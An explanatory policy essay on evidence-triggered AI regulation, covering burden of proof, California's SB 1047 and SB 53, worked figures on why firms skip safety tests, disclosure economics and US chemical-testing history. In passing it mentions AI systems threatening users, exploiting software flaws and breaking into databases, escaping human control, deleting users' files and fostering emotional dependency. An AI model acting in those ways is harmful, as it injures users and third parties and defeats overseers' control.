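# Who gathers the evidence when AI rules tighten only after harm is shown

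## How rules that wait for evidence work, and why AI policy uses them

An evidence-triggered rule is a legal rule whose stricter requirements apply only once a stated kind of evidence of harm or danger exists. Until then, companies have lighter duties or none. Regulators of chemicals, medicines and pollution have long used such rules. Since about 2024, the idea has also recurred in debates about artificial intelligence, especially about the large general-purpose models trained by a handful of companies, usually called frontier developers. Lawmakers do not know how much damage these models will do, or what kind, and many do not want to burden a young industry needlessly. An evidence-triggered rule lets them legislate before they have answers.

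### Trigger, default and burden of proof

Any such rule has a trigger, which is the finding or event that brings the stricter requirements into force. It also has a default, which is what the law allows or forbids while the evidence is missing, and a burden of proof, which determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if there is none.

Under an imaginary statute, any company may offer a chatbot to the public without asking permission. If the national safety authority shows that a chatbot gives people without scientific training real help towards a biological weapon, the company must withdraw it until it has fixed the fault. The trigger is the authority's finding, and the default is that the chatbot stays on the market. The burden of proof lies on the authority, so if it presents no evidence at the hearing, the company may keep offering the chatbot.

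If nobody runs the test, the chatbot stays on the market, just as it would if a careful team had run the test and found nothing. Most of the difficulties with evidence-triggered rules arise because a missing result has the same legal consequence as a clean one.

Drafters can change each part of the rule separately. If they make the trigger an actual injury instead of a bad test result, the stricter requirements arrive later, perhaps much later. If they reverse the default, so that no chatbot may go on sale until someone has shown it to be safe, the company can't sell its chatbot while the evidence is missing. They can also split the burden of proof. A statute might leave the chatbot on the market but require the company to run the test and hand over the result, while the public still bears the loss if the result is inconclusive. Lawyers call the duty to supply evidence the burden of production,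 and the risk of losing when the evidence is inconclusive the burden of persuasion.

Some thresholds in AI law are not triggers in this sense, because they apply without anyone having to show that a model is dangerous. Several American laws apply to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, a measure of size that the developer knows before release. Such a threshold spares the state the search for evidence, but it covers some harmless large models and misses some dangerous small ones.

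### Rules on conduct and rules on information

A drafter also has to decide which kind of requirement should wait until the trigger is met. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. The paper uses food as a comparison, where a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a compulsory nutrition label is process. For AI, a ban on releasing a certain kind of model is substantive, while duties to register a model, test it, or keep or publish records of the tests are process rules.

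The line between process rules and substantive rules is not always clear. A duty to test before release is a process rule, but if the law also forbids releasing a model that fails, the test becomes part of a substantive rule. Shutdown rules can take either form. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, included obligations concerning the full shutdown of a model, which people called a kill switch. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from a Washington think tank, lists this among the bill's most controversial provisions. Casper and colleagues would have developers document whether they have a shutdown procedure and what it is, so a developer without one could comply by stating that it has none.

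Casper and colleagues' central argument is that limited scientific understanding counts in favour of process rules, because they produce the missing knowledge. They accept that it can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. A ban aimed at the wrong thing deprives people of useful products. On this view, a drafter might reasonably set a demanding trigger for a ban and none for a duty to test.

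### The veto of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of large models, and the firms that supply their computing power, to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted that California might well need to act alone, but insisted that its approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

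People on both sides have quoted that line as a plea to wait, but Newsom also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and asked for proactive guardrails. He objected largely to the threshold. The bill covered models based on their cost and the computation used to build them, so it might miss a small specialised model that was just as dangerous, while holding a large one to stringent standards even for basic functions. He wanted the law to be based on actual risks, including whether a system makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He rejected both catastrophe as the trigger and size as the threshold, which leaves evidence of risk, and somebody has to gather it. Newsom pointed to guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and risk analyses by state agencies, but he did not propose requiring developers to supply what those bodies would need.

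Zoe Lofgren and several other members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 had also written to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, responded to the veto in a California State Senate press release. He rejected the implication that the bill had no empirical basis, and objected that AI companies' voluntary promises are unenforceable and, in his view, seldom serve the public.

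### How much evidence to demand

Wallsten, Oh Lam and Lovin (2025) made a respectable economic case for waiting in *Comments filed with the Office of Science and Technology Policy*, written for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, when the White House asked for advice on its AI plan. They argued that any rule restricting AI to prevent a harm may also prevent a benefit, and that a regulator has to count both. The lost benefit is easy to overlook because few people complain about the absence of a product that never reached the market. Regulators should also compare harms with a baseline. If an AI system makes biased decisions, for example, they should ask whether the human it replaces was even more biased.

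Wallsten and colleagues argued that a model escaping human control could do enormous harm but is very unlikely, and that nobody has a reliable estimate of either the harm or its probability. Anyone who writes a strict rule on that basis is therefore assuming that the risk is large enough to justify it. They criticized President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI for making this assumption, and called its computing threshold arbitrary. They described the European Union's approach as a reversal of the burden of proof, in which developers generally have to prove safety and regulators do not have to identify harms. Their advice was to "measure and monitor first", with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, developing the standards.

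This is a strong argument against early bans, but it has little detail about who would do the measuring. A federal agency can define a good test of whether a chatbot helps people make weapons, but the company holds the records of what users have asked the chatbot. Wallsten and colleagues asked for systematic collection of evidence, though they did not propose requiring any developer to contribute.

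Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors took a middle position in a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues quote at length. They reserved the high evidentiary standard for "highly committal policy" and asked for research on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with search engines and other existing tools. They also wanted a blueprint matching policy responses to different future conditions. With such a blueprint, people who disagree about whether a danger will appear in one year or in twenty can still agree today on what should happen when it does, which is probably the best reason to write evidence-triggered rules.

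Members of this camp also want policy to generate evidence as well as follow it. They favour testing before release, monitoring after it, disclosure to governments and the public, and legal protection for outside researchers. Casper and colleagues found the 2024 version too vague to act on because it called for incident reporting and evaluations without giving regulators a specific role in either. They also reported that five of the seventeen authors had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. That is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it doesn't weaken the argument for a blueprint.

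Casper and colleagues object to a high bar because the evidence that reaches lawmakers is a skewed sample. Developers choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also far easier to measure than others. Researchers can count a model's openly hateful statements more easily than they can measure the subtler bias that remains after training removes those statements. A record without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew, and those successes helped engineers to discount the warnings. These examples don't show how large the skew is in AI today, but they do show that lawmakers can receive too little evidence of harm, in which case those who wait for a set amount will act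 too late.

As a remedy, they propose 15 measures that a government could adopt without first deciding which AI risks are real. This table groups the measures by who would do the work.

| Who does the work | Measures |
|---|---|
| Government | Set up an institute to study AI risks and evaluate systems |
| Developers | Register frontier models; document their intended behaviour and basic facts; report computing use; assess risks internally; report plans to reduce them; monitor and report on use after release; document security measures; document shutdown procedures; report serious incidents; label AI-generated content |
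| Outside assessors and employees | Assess risks independently; report violations under whistleblower protection |
| Courts and the public | Read the documentation, with redactions for the public; compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers |

Most of the list deliberately concerns paperwork. If the law makes a developer document the dangers it knows of, and courts and authorities can read the documents, the developer has a reason to make sure it can show that it dealt with those dangers. Without such a law, developers have a reason to avoid writing dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice that warns companies about engineers who report a design hazard by email, because an opposing lawyer may later show the email to a jury.

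In February 2025 they also checked seven jurisdictions against the list. The European Union had nine of the measures in full and five in part. The United States had one, its AI Safety Institute, and so did the United Kingdom.

### Burden and the slippery slope

Critics can object that fifteen sets of documents are a burden. Casper and colleagues reply that the burden is far lighter than that of substantive rules, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding items, such as risk assessments and staged releases. This reply is stronger for those three companies than for a small one. It also somewhat weakens the case for a law, which would bring in little new evidence to the extent that developers already do what it requires. The law would be useful mainly for requiring tests that developers would otherwise skip, and those tests would add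 a real burden.

The slippery-slope worry is that information collected under mild rules will be used to justify harsh ones, or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues concede that this does happen and can hurt companies. But the law would tighten only if lawmakers read the evidence and found it persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. It would also be odd to shield a democratic society from information about the products it uses.

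That seems like the right answer to the public, but it does nothing to reassure the developer. A company that expects its own findings to bring on stricter rules has a reason to produce fewer findings, and that reason gets stronger the more faithfully lawmakers follow the evidence.

### The evidence dilemma and the law in December 2026

By late 2026, part of the missing evidence had arrived. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by a group under Scott Singer, Ziosi (2026) points out that models have now been recorded finding and exploiting unknown software flaws and breaking into external databases, dangers once thought hypothetical. This evidence weakens Wallsten and colleagues' March 2025 claim that very little evidence existed about whether to regulate at all, but it has not shown lawmakers which rules would work.

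Ziosi describes an evidence dilemma in which AI changes so fast that an early response may entrench ineffective policies, while a late one may leave society exposed to serious harm. The usual way to handle this is to learn more in the meantime, which is how the Carnegie group understands SB 53, the law California passed a year after the veto. The state trusts frontier developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives public bodies powers to verify the claims. The evidence then informs later policy. SB 53 therefore imposes process duties from the start but leaves anything stricter to the legislature. The law doesn't specify what finding would bring tougher rules, so they depend on enough lawmakers being convinced.

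Politics also favoured this approach. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state bills after SB 1047 shifted from liability towards transparency, and CSIS found that the most burdensome proposals failed while those close to existing industry practice became law. Support extends well beyond people who worry about catastrophe. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually wary of regulation, endorses mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too quickly for prescriptive rules.

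California, New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws that follow a common template. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but the main Illinois duties start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European Union has a broader binding law, the AI Act, but an amendment in July 2026 delayed the duties for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, the National Law Review reported. Congress has passed no frontier AI law. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 relies on voluntary testing and states that it does not create mandatory licensing, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Senate negotiators have since drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to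 Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

The June order followed evidence from a developer. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security flaws. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly considered government review of the most capable models before release, but settled for the voluntary scheme. On 12 June the federal government barred people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. A rule that waits for evidence needs someone with both the means and the reason to find it. Anthropic had the means to discover what its model could do and disclosed the danger, and within about two months it faced restrictions on its own products. An outside researcher might have had every reason to look for the same danger, but could not have tested a model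 that the company had not yet released.

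## Working out what a firm gains by not looking

If Anthropic had never tested its model, it would have had no danger to disclose. The following calculation uses invented figures, in millions of dollars, to show how strong the temptation to skip such a test can be.

A company sells a product that has a 0.1 chance of being harmful. A study would cost 2 and would be certain to find any harm. The company must report a harmful finding, which triggers restrictions that cost it 200. If the product is harmful and the company doesn't run the study, there is a 0.2 chance that an outsider, such as a journalist, a university laboratory or an injured customer, will discover the harm. That would cost the company 500, because it would pay liability on top of the cost of the restrictions.

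Investigating costs the company 2 + 0.1 × 200 = 22 on average, while not investigating costs 0.1 × 0.2 × 500 = 10. The company therefore saves 12 on average by not investigating, and it doesn't have to lie or hide anything. Economists and lawyers use the term strategic ignorance for choosing not to investigate because a bad finding would cost more than not knowing.

Skipping the study hurts the public much more than it helps the company. Suppose a harmful product does 1,000 of damage unless someone stops it. Outsiders miss the harm four times in five, so without the study the public can expect damage of at least 0.1 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 80, compared with the 12 the company saves.

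### What would change the answer

The company looks only if the chance of outside detection times the cost of being found out exceeds the cost of the study divided by the chance of harm, plus the cost of the restrictions. In the example, the first amount is 0.2 × 500 = 100 and the second is 2/0.1 + 200 = 220, so the company doesn't look. A drafter can try to change any of these quantities or add a new one. This table changes one part of the example at a time.

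| What changes | In the example | The company looks if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Outside detection chance | 0.2 | above 0.44 |
| Cost to the company when outsiders find the harm | 500 | above 1,100 |
| Expected penalty for not looking | 0 | above 12 |
| Restrictions on a company that reports its own harm | 200 | below 80 |
| Cost of leaving a product unstudied, under the default | 0 | 200, if the full restrictions apply until the study is done |
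| Cost of the study | 2 | no value works |

The last row suggests that research grants would not solve the problem. Even if the study were free, the total would be 20 for looking and 10 for not looking, because the company fears what the study might find far more than its price.

The more likely a firm thinks harm is, the more it gains by not looking, as long as restrictions would cost it more than the expected cost of being found out. If the chance of harm rises from 0.1 to 0.5, looking costs 102 and not looking costs 50, so the gain from not looking grows from 12 to 52.

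More than doubling the outside detection chance would be hard, and harder if discovery comes late. If outsiders would need ten years to find the harm, a company that discounts future costs at 7% a year counts the 500 as about 254 today, so the outside detection chance would have to exceed about 0.87. That chance may start out very low for some AI harms. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) describes harms from long relationships with AI assistants that build up too gradually for the user to notice, such as emotional dependency and a weakening grip on reality. A developer that monitors many users could see the pattern, but an outsider usually couldn't.

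A penalty for not looking doesn't require such an outsider, but the authority has to notice that the study is missing. If it catches half the companies that skip the study, the fine must exceed 24 for the expected penalty to exceed 12. The penalty also has to depend on the quality of the study, because a company that is required to do one would prefer to do it badly. Its total cost would be 17 with a study that misses half of all harms, compared with 22 with an equally expensive study that misses none.

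Lighter restrictions for companies that report themselves, which lawyers call leniency, are the only remedy in the table that reduces what a company loses from a bad finding. They also leave a harmful product under weaker control, unless the company gets a smaller fine rather than looser safety measures. A 0.3 chance of outside detection and restrictions of 120 for self-reporters would each fail alone, but together they make the company's expected loss 14 if it looks and 15 if it doesn't.

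Changing the default has the largest effect. If the law restricts every unstudied product as though it were harmful, not looking costs the company 200, while looking still costs 22. A much milder default would also make looking cheaper than not looking, provided it costs the company more than 22. But a company will drop a product that earns less than it would cost to study, even if the product is safe.

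### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

So far the company has had to report what it finds. Suppose instead that it may keep a bad result to itself, and that a clean result is worth 5 because it reassures customers. The test costs 2 and comes out clean nine times in ten, so the reassurance is worth 4.5 on average. If the result is bad, the company says nothing and runs the same risk of outside discovery as before. That risk costs 10 on average whether or not the company tests. Testing therefore costs 2 − 4.5 + 10 = 7.5 and not testing costs 10, so the company tests.

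If the law then requires the company to disclose bad results, testing costs it 2 − 4.5 + 20 = 17.5, so it stops testing and the authority has no test results to read.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) analyze the general case in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, each firm makes a different product, doesn't know how much harm the product does, and can pay to find out. The cost varies from firm to firm, so more firms pay it when the information is more valuable. They prove that the information is worth more to a firm that doesn't have to disclose it. The obvious reason is that such a firm can hide a bad result and keep its customers.

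The other reason is how buyers interpret silence. Where disclosure is compulsory and the state enforces it, buyers believe that a silent firm doesn't know how harmful its product is, and they assume the harm is about average. Where disclosure is voluntary, they suspect the firm of hiding something and pay less. Compulsory disclosure therefore reduces what a firm loses by staying ignorant, in addition to making it riskier to find out about harm.

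Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off. Compulsory disclosure gives buyers everything firms know, while voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test. Firms that get good results publish them, so people buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided.

That advantage is of little use to someone drafting an evidence-triggered rule. The extra tests give buyers more good news, but firms withhold the bad results, which are the ones that would trigger the rule. Those results might still do some good, because a firm that privately learns of a fault may fix it. The model leaves this out, since its firms can't alter a product after learning how harmful it is. But a regulator who gives up compulsory disclosure to encourage testing is relying entirely on those private fixes.

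It would be better to pair a duty to disclose with a duty to investigate. Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. For example, American rules required bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test for fire resistance but not for poisonous smoke.

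### Why buyers don't assume the worst

Buyers could solve the problem themselves by assuming the worst about any company that has tested its product but won't publish the result. The safest silent company would then publish to escape suspicion, the next safest would follow, and soon only the worst would be silent. Economists call this unravelling, and in theory it makes disclosure laws unnecessary.

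Buyers can be sure that a silent company is harmful only if they know it has a result to publish. Suppose 100 companies each have the 0.1 chance of harm from the example. If everyone knows that all 100 have tested, about 90 publish clean results and buyers can be sure that the ten silent ones are harmful. If only 50 have tested and buyers can't tell which, about 45 publish clean results, five hide bad ones, and the other 50 have nothing to publish. About ten of the 55 silent companies are harmful, or 18%. That is worse than the average of 10%, but many buyers would accept it. The five companies with bad results can, as Polinsky and Shavell put it, "ride on the coattails" of those that never tested.

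A company that has run no tests would like to prove it, but in the model no private auditor can certify this. The state is better placed to check because it can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath. So a drafter who can't get compulsory disclosure of results could instead require companies to register each test before they run it. Buyers would then at least know to distrust a company that registered a test but didn't disclose the results.

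Buyers also have little reason to care about harm that falls on somebody else. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) distinguish AI harms to users from harms that users impose on others, such as fraud and political polarisation. Not buying a product protects people only from the first kind. A bank that buys a coding model loses nothing directly when a criminal uses the same model to break into a hospital. Even perfectly informed customers would therefore put little pressure on the developer over harms to others.

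### What liability adds

Liability ought to give firms more reason to test, since it makes them pay for harm, but how much more depends on the legal standard. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law demands. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms take exactly that much care and never pay, so they have the same reasons to test as they would without liability. This result concerns care in making the product. A court that treated failure to investigate as negligent in itself would add a penalty for not looking. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* proposes something close to this for AI assistants. It argues that "the not-knowing is itself the violation", because developers cultivate their users' reliance and so owe them a duty to know about possible harms.

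Under strict liability a firm pays for the harm however careful it was. Buyers expect full compensation, so they no longer need to worry about risk, and it makes no difference whether the law compels disclosure. The firm still gains by learning the risk, because it can then set a price that covers the claims. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, had already reached a stronger result for people deciding whether to investigate a danger they might create. Someone who will pay for all the harm has the same reason to investigate as society does, so strict liability leads to the right amount of investigation. With products, the firm's incentives match society's less closely, because a firm with market power doesn't capture everything its customers gain from better information. It may therefore investigate too little, or occasionally too much.

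Both results assume that victims collect damages. In the worked example, the chance of outside detection would then be 1, and not looking would cost the company 50, compared with 22 for the study. In practice, victims have to discover that they have been harmed, identify the product and prove the connection, and the company must still have the money to pay. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that the company was careless, but they still have to discover the harm.

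### Wagner's ignorance equilibrium

In *Commons Ignorance* (2004), Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, finds the same incentive in American environmental law and calls the result an "ignorance equilibrium". The Environmental Protection Agency has to produce evidence before it can restrict most products or pollutants, and injured people have to prove causation before they can win damages. A company is usually best placed to supply both kinds of evidence, but both would be used against it. So it does no research, the agency lacks the evidence to act, and neither can change the situation alone.

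Research also offers the company little gain from a good result and a large loss from a bad one. A study that finds no cancer in rats shows only that one kind of exposure did not cause one kind of disease in one species, and advertising that result is unlikely to impress shoppers. A study that does find cancer damages the product at once, even if it is unclear what the result means for people.

A company that studies its products when its competitors don't may be the only one to suffer for it. Wagner cites evidence that the agency tended to regulate the substances it had most data on, which weren't necessarily the most dangerous. Customers may then switch to an unstudied substitute that is just as harmful. Reporting duties discourage research further when companies have no duty to investigate. Makers of pesticides and toxic substances had to tell the agency about adverse findings, and Wagner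 observes that they could avoid having any to report by not assessing their products.

In 1984 the National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, found no toxicity testing for about 80% of the toxic substances in commerce. That figure can't show why companies hadn't tested, since research is expensive and some would have skipped it even with nothing to fear. Court records come closer to showing the reason. In 1980 federal disease investigators linked an outbreak of toxic shock syndrome to tampons, and found the bacterium responsible within a few weeks of starting a second study. Johnson & Johnson had received 150 complaints of the more serious kind since 1975. A court found that, by the time of a later trial, the company had still not studied whether its tampons were connected with infection.

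Lawsuits are a biased sample because they include companies that didn't look and whose customers were hurt, but leave out those that looked and fixed the fault. Wagner's cases show that strategic ignorance happens and can last for years, but not how common it is.

### Reasons to look

Companies do study faults that might embarrass them, and the calculation partly explains why. A company looks when it can repair the fault for less than 80, because it then avoids the full restrictions. It also looks when customers would soon notice the fault anyway, so the developer of a coding assistant that deletes users' files has good reason to find the fault first. Ordinary concern for product quality therefore produces a good deal of safety research, but it produces the least where harm is slow, scattered or expensive to fix.

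Reputation can lead a company to test by making a clean result more valuable. In the example a clean result is worth 5 to the company, but if it were worth more than 13.3, the company would test even under a duty to disclose. A clean result could easily be worth that much to a developer that sells to banks or hospitals. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) points out that companies publish evaluation results partly to market their models as more capable than their competitors'. But it found that only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed any evaluations of how well their safety measures work. One reason may be that developers are reluctant to share test results that point to inadequate safeguards, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests.

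A developer that reveals a danger before it has a remedy also invites lawsuits and criticism that can damage its reputation. For this reason, participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, or legal protection, for those who disclose early.

Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos Preview is a striking but imperfect counterexample to the theory, because the hacking skill that makes the model dangerous also makes it impressive. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Even if that charge is unfair, a finding of this kind has a commercial value that a finding of emotional dependency lacks. In the worked example, a bad result would have to bring the company more than 120 in prestige or sales to make looking worthwhile. Findings about dangerous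 capabilities may sometimes bring that much, but evidence that a chatbot harms lonely people almost certainly won't, so companies are likely to disclose least voluntarily about harms of that second kind.

Recruitment, like reputation, probably gives AI developers a reason to allow research that could produce awkward results. They compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom care deeply about safety and want to publish, and a company that forbids such research may lose them. This reason is weaker at companies that have few such researchers or can easily replace them.

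Fear of later liability can encourage testing or discourage it. In the earlier example of the company that may hide a bad result, if a court would punish the company more harshly for having known, raising the cost of discovery from 500 to more than 625, it stops testing again. This worry is realistic, since a Kansas court upheld punitive damages against A.H. Robins, the maker of the Dalkon Shield contraceptive, partly because the company had dropped or concealed studies with unfavourable results.

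Not testing a product can also hurt a company in court, however. Merrell Dow did little safety research on its morning-sickness drug Bendectin, and Wagner reports that the lack of testing contributed to early verdicts against the company. Later evidence suggested that the drug caused birth defects very rarely, if ever, but research on it peaked only after the verdicts, so the company had left itself without the evidence to defend a safe product.

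The law can strengthen this reason to look by presuming against a company when evidence is missing. Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, courts presume that a product was defective if the company fails to comply with an order to disclose evidence (Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues, *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, 2026). They may also presume against the company in scientifically complex cases. The company can rebut these presumptions more easily if it has done the research. Wagner found a similar effect in cancer regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency assumed that even tiny doses of a carcinogen do some harm, and industry responded by paying for research into how cancers develop, since under that assumption the findings could hardly make its position worse.

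### Harms that appear only in use

Some evidence is missing because nobody could have collected it before release. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, distinguishes "lab learning", in which researchers discover harm without general use of the product, from learning by doing, in which harm shows up only as people adopt it. Researchers in a lab can measure a system's direct effects but have trouble measuring effects that depend on everyone adapting to it. For example, a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change how millions of people behave.

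If people can learn whether an AI system is harmful only by using it, waiting for evidence before release can mean waiting forever. Suppose a system brings benefits of 1 in each of two years and has a 0.3 chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 5 each year. Releasing it for a single year has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5. But suppose a full release in the first year reveals for certain whether the system is harmful, and the government can withdraw it before the second. The 0.7 chance of a safe second year then adds 0.7, bringing the total to +0.2. In Gans's model, a government that cares about the public would release the system in order to learn.

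The result changes if nobody can undo the release. A government could then be stuck with a harmful system, so a government that was otherwise inclined to adopt it fully may do better to start slowly. For example, once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies. Gans's argument therefore supports early release mainly for systems that a company runs on its own servers and can switch off.

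Gans also assumes that use produces evidence and that the government sees it. In practice, the developer can choose not to analyse its usage records. Releasing the product somewhat raises the chance that outsiders will detect the harm, since more people are exposed to it, but the developer must still decide whether to look. Gans gives a good reason not to demand all the evidence before release, but no reason to expect it afterwards without a duty to collect it.

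### Models of AI developers who choose whether to test

Most recent formal models of AI regulation cover how much effort companies put into safety but leave out the decision to investigate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a typical example, shows that a weak safety standard can reduce safety if it applies only to the companies that adapt a general-purpose AI model for particular uses.

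Guerreiro and colleagues let the developer choose between releasing its system to everyone and first running a beta test with a limited group of users to learn about its risks. The developer in their model tests less well than society would like because it is more optimistic about the risks than the public is and doesn't count all the harm that falls on outsiders, not because it fears what a test might show. A tax equal to the expected harm doesn't fully correct this, because the developer's response depends on its private beliefs, which the regulator can't observe. They propose approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow full release or require a limited test, and then uses the test results to decide whether to allow wider release.

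This in effect restricts some unstudied products by default, and in the model it works whatever the developer believes. It works partly because any information from the test automatically becomes public. An earlier version by Guerreiro and colleagues found that compulsory testing was not enough by itself, but came close to the best outcome when combined with liability for harm to others, provided testing was cheap.

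Ding instead models a laboratory that already has verified evidence of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. A warning helps defenders prepare, but a rival may take it as a sign that the laboratory has made progress and speed up its own research. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. In Ding's numerical illustration, 18% of advanced laboratories with evidence of danger publish it, compared with 28% of the others. Larger rewards for publishing lead to more warnings but also more racing, and beyond a certain point the warnings increase the risk of an accident.

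A confidential channel to defenders works much better. When Ding adds one that attracts nearly the same reward, about 31% of advanced laboratories and 33% of the others report the danger, either publicly or confidentially. The chance that a public warning sets off a race drops from 61% to 8%. These figures are invented, like those in the worked example, but the mechanism bears directly on the choice between looking and not looking. Companies fear a bad result partly because of how competitors will react, and an authority that can receive the result in confidence removes that fear without relaxing any safety requirement.

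## Deciding what happens when no evidence exists

In the worked example, changing the default had a larger effect than any other remedy, because the default determines what a company loses by leaving a product unstudied. A legislature can let companies sell an unstudied product freely, allow sales under conditions, or keep the product off the market until someone has studied it. The United States and Europe have tried all three in their chemical laws, sometimes on the same substances, so their experience is useful for seeing how companies respond.

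### Needing data to demand data

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976 to cover industrial chemicals. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began its reviews in 1979, about 62,000 of these chemicals were already on the market. They stayed on sale, and their makers had to test them only if the EPA adopted a rule requiring it under section 4 of the Act.

To adopt such a rule, the EPA had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary to fill the gap. It also had to find either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" to people or nature, or that companies made a lot of it and it might reach many people or enter the environment in large amounts.

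The EPA had to make these findings before it could demand data, but it mostly lacked the information to make them. To suspect a chemical of being toxic, its scientists needed a study of that chemical or a closely related one. The volume route required no sign of toxicity, but the agency had to work out how many people were exposed to the chemical, how much of it they were exposed to, for how long, and whether they breathed it in or absorbed it through the skin.

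The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results after a quarter of a century. Its report *Chemical Regulation* (2005) found that the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals, about 0.3%, and had carried out internal reviews of about 2%. A test rule took two to ten years to finish. In 1998 the EPA looked for public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year. It found all six basic kinds of screening data for 7% of them and none for 43%.

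The EPA had restricted five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals since 1976. One was asbestos, and its case shows that a shortage of data was not the only obstacle. The agency started work on a rule in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies, and banned almost all asbestos products in 1989. Two years later a federal appeals court sent parts of the rule back because the EPA had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to protect people adequately. If a law makes it easier to demand tests but keeps the burden of proof for restrictions this heavy, the resulting studies will change very little.

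None of this proves that companies avoided testing out of fear. GAO's simpler explanation is that some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and could take more than a year, and companies had no incentive to run them. Because the EPA restricted so few chemicals, a bad result may also have carried less risk of regulation than the law suggests, though it could still lead to lawsuits and lost customers.

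The EPA made more progress in 1998, when it invited companies to volunteer basic data on about 2,800 high-volume chemicals. They agreed to cover all but about 300. Perhaps nobody cared enough about those 300 to pay for the work, or perhaps some makers worried about what they would find. With a voluntary program, a regulator can't tell which reason applies and can't compel companies to take part.

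### New chemicals and the 90-day clock

TSCA treated new chemicals differently. A company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it began production and hand over any test data it had, but it didn't have to run any tests. If the agency took no action in that time, production could begin. Most notices contained no test data, and only about 15% contained data on health or safety.

Where it had no test data, the EPA used computer models that compared each new molecule with similar ones that scientists had already tested. GAO describes a 2001 industry study in which the models predicted toxicity to trout very well but were wrong about the growth of algae in roughly a quarter of cases. More data, including data on harmless chemicals, would have improved the models. Section 8(e) of TSCA required companies to report signs of substantial risk, and the EPA later accused DuPont of failing to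 do so. But companies generally did not have to submit results that showed no harm.

Even so, the EPA's reviews led to protective action on over 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, about one in nine. Companies withdrew more than 1,600 notices. The agency put more than 1,200 chemicals under orders that required workplace controls, toxicity tests once production reached a certain volume, or both. For about 570 others, it required another notice before any significant new use.

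The comparison with five restrictions on existing chemicals isn't quite fair, since many of these steps were mild, and a chemical that nobody makes yet has no established producers or customers to defend it. But the law gave the EPA a power over new chemicals that it lacked over existing ones. If the agency had too little information to judge a new chemical and thought it might present an unreasonable risk, it could limit production until the data arrived, which shifted the burden of missing data to the company.

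This power had a drawback. EPA officials told GAO that when the agency asked for test data on a new chemical with an uncertain market, companies often dropped it because they doubted that sales would cover the cost of the tests. Some of those chemicals were probably harmless, and some may have been safer than the old ones they would have replaced.

### How strong a suspicion has to be

A dispute about gloves settled how much evidence the EPA needed before it could order tests. Companies used 2-ethylhexanoic acid to make other industrial products, and about 400 workers handled 20 to 25 million pounds of it a year. The EPA had animal studies suggesting that the acid harmed the liver and caused fetal malformations, and it knew that structurally similar chemicals had caused cancer in animals, but it had no direct proof that the acid touched anyone's skin. The Chemical Manufacturers Association,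 a trade group, replied with a survey showing that workers wore gloves and a study of how well the gloves kept chemicals out.

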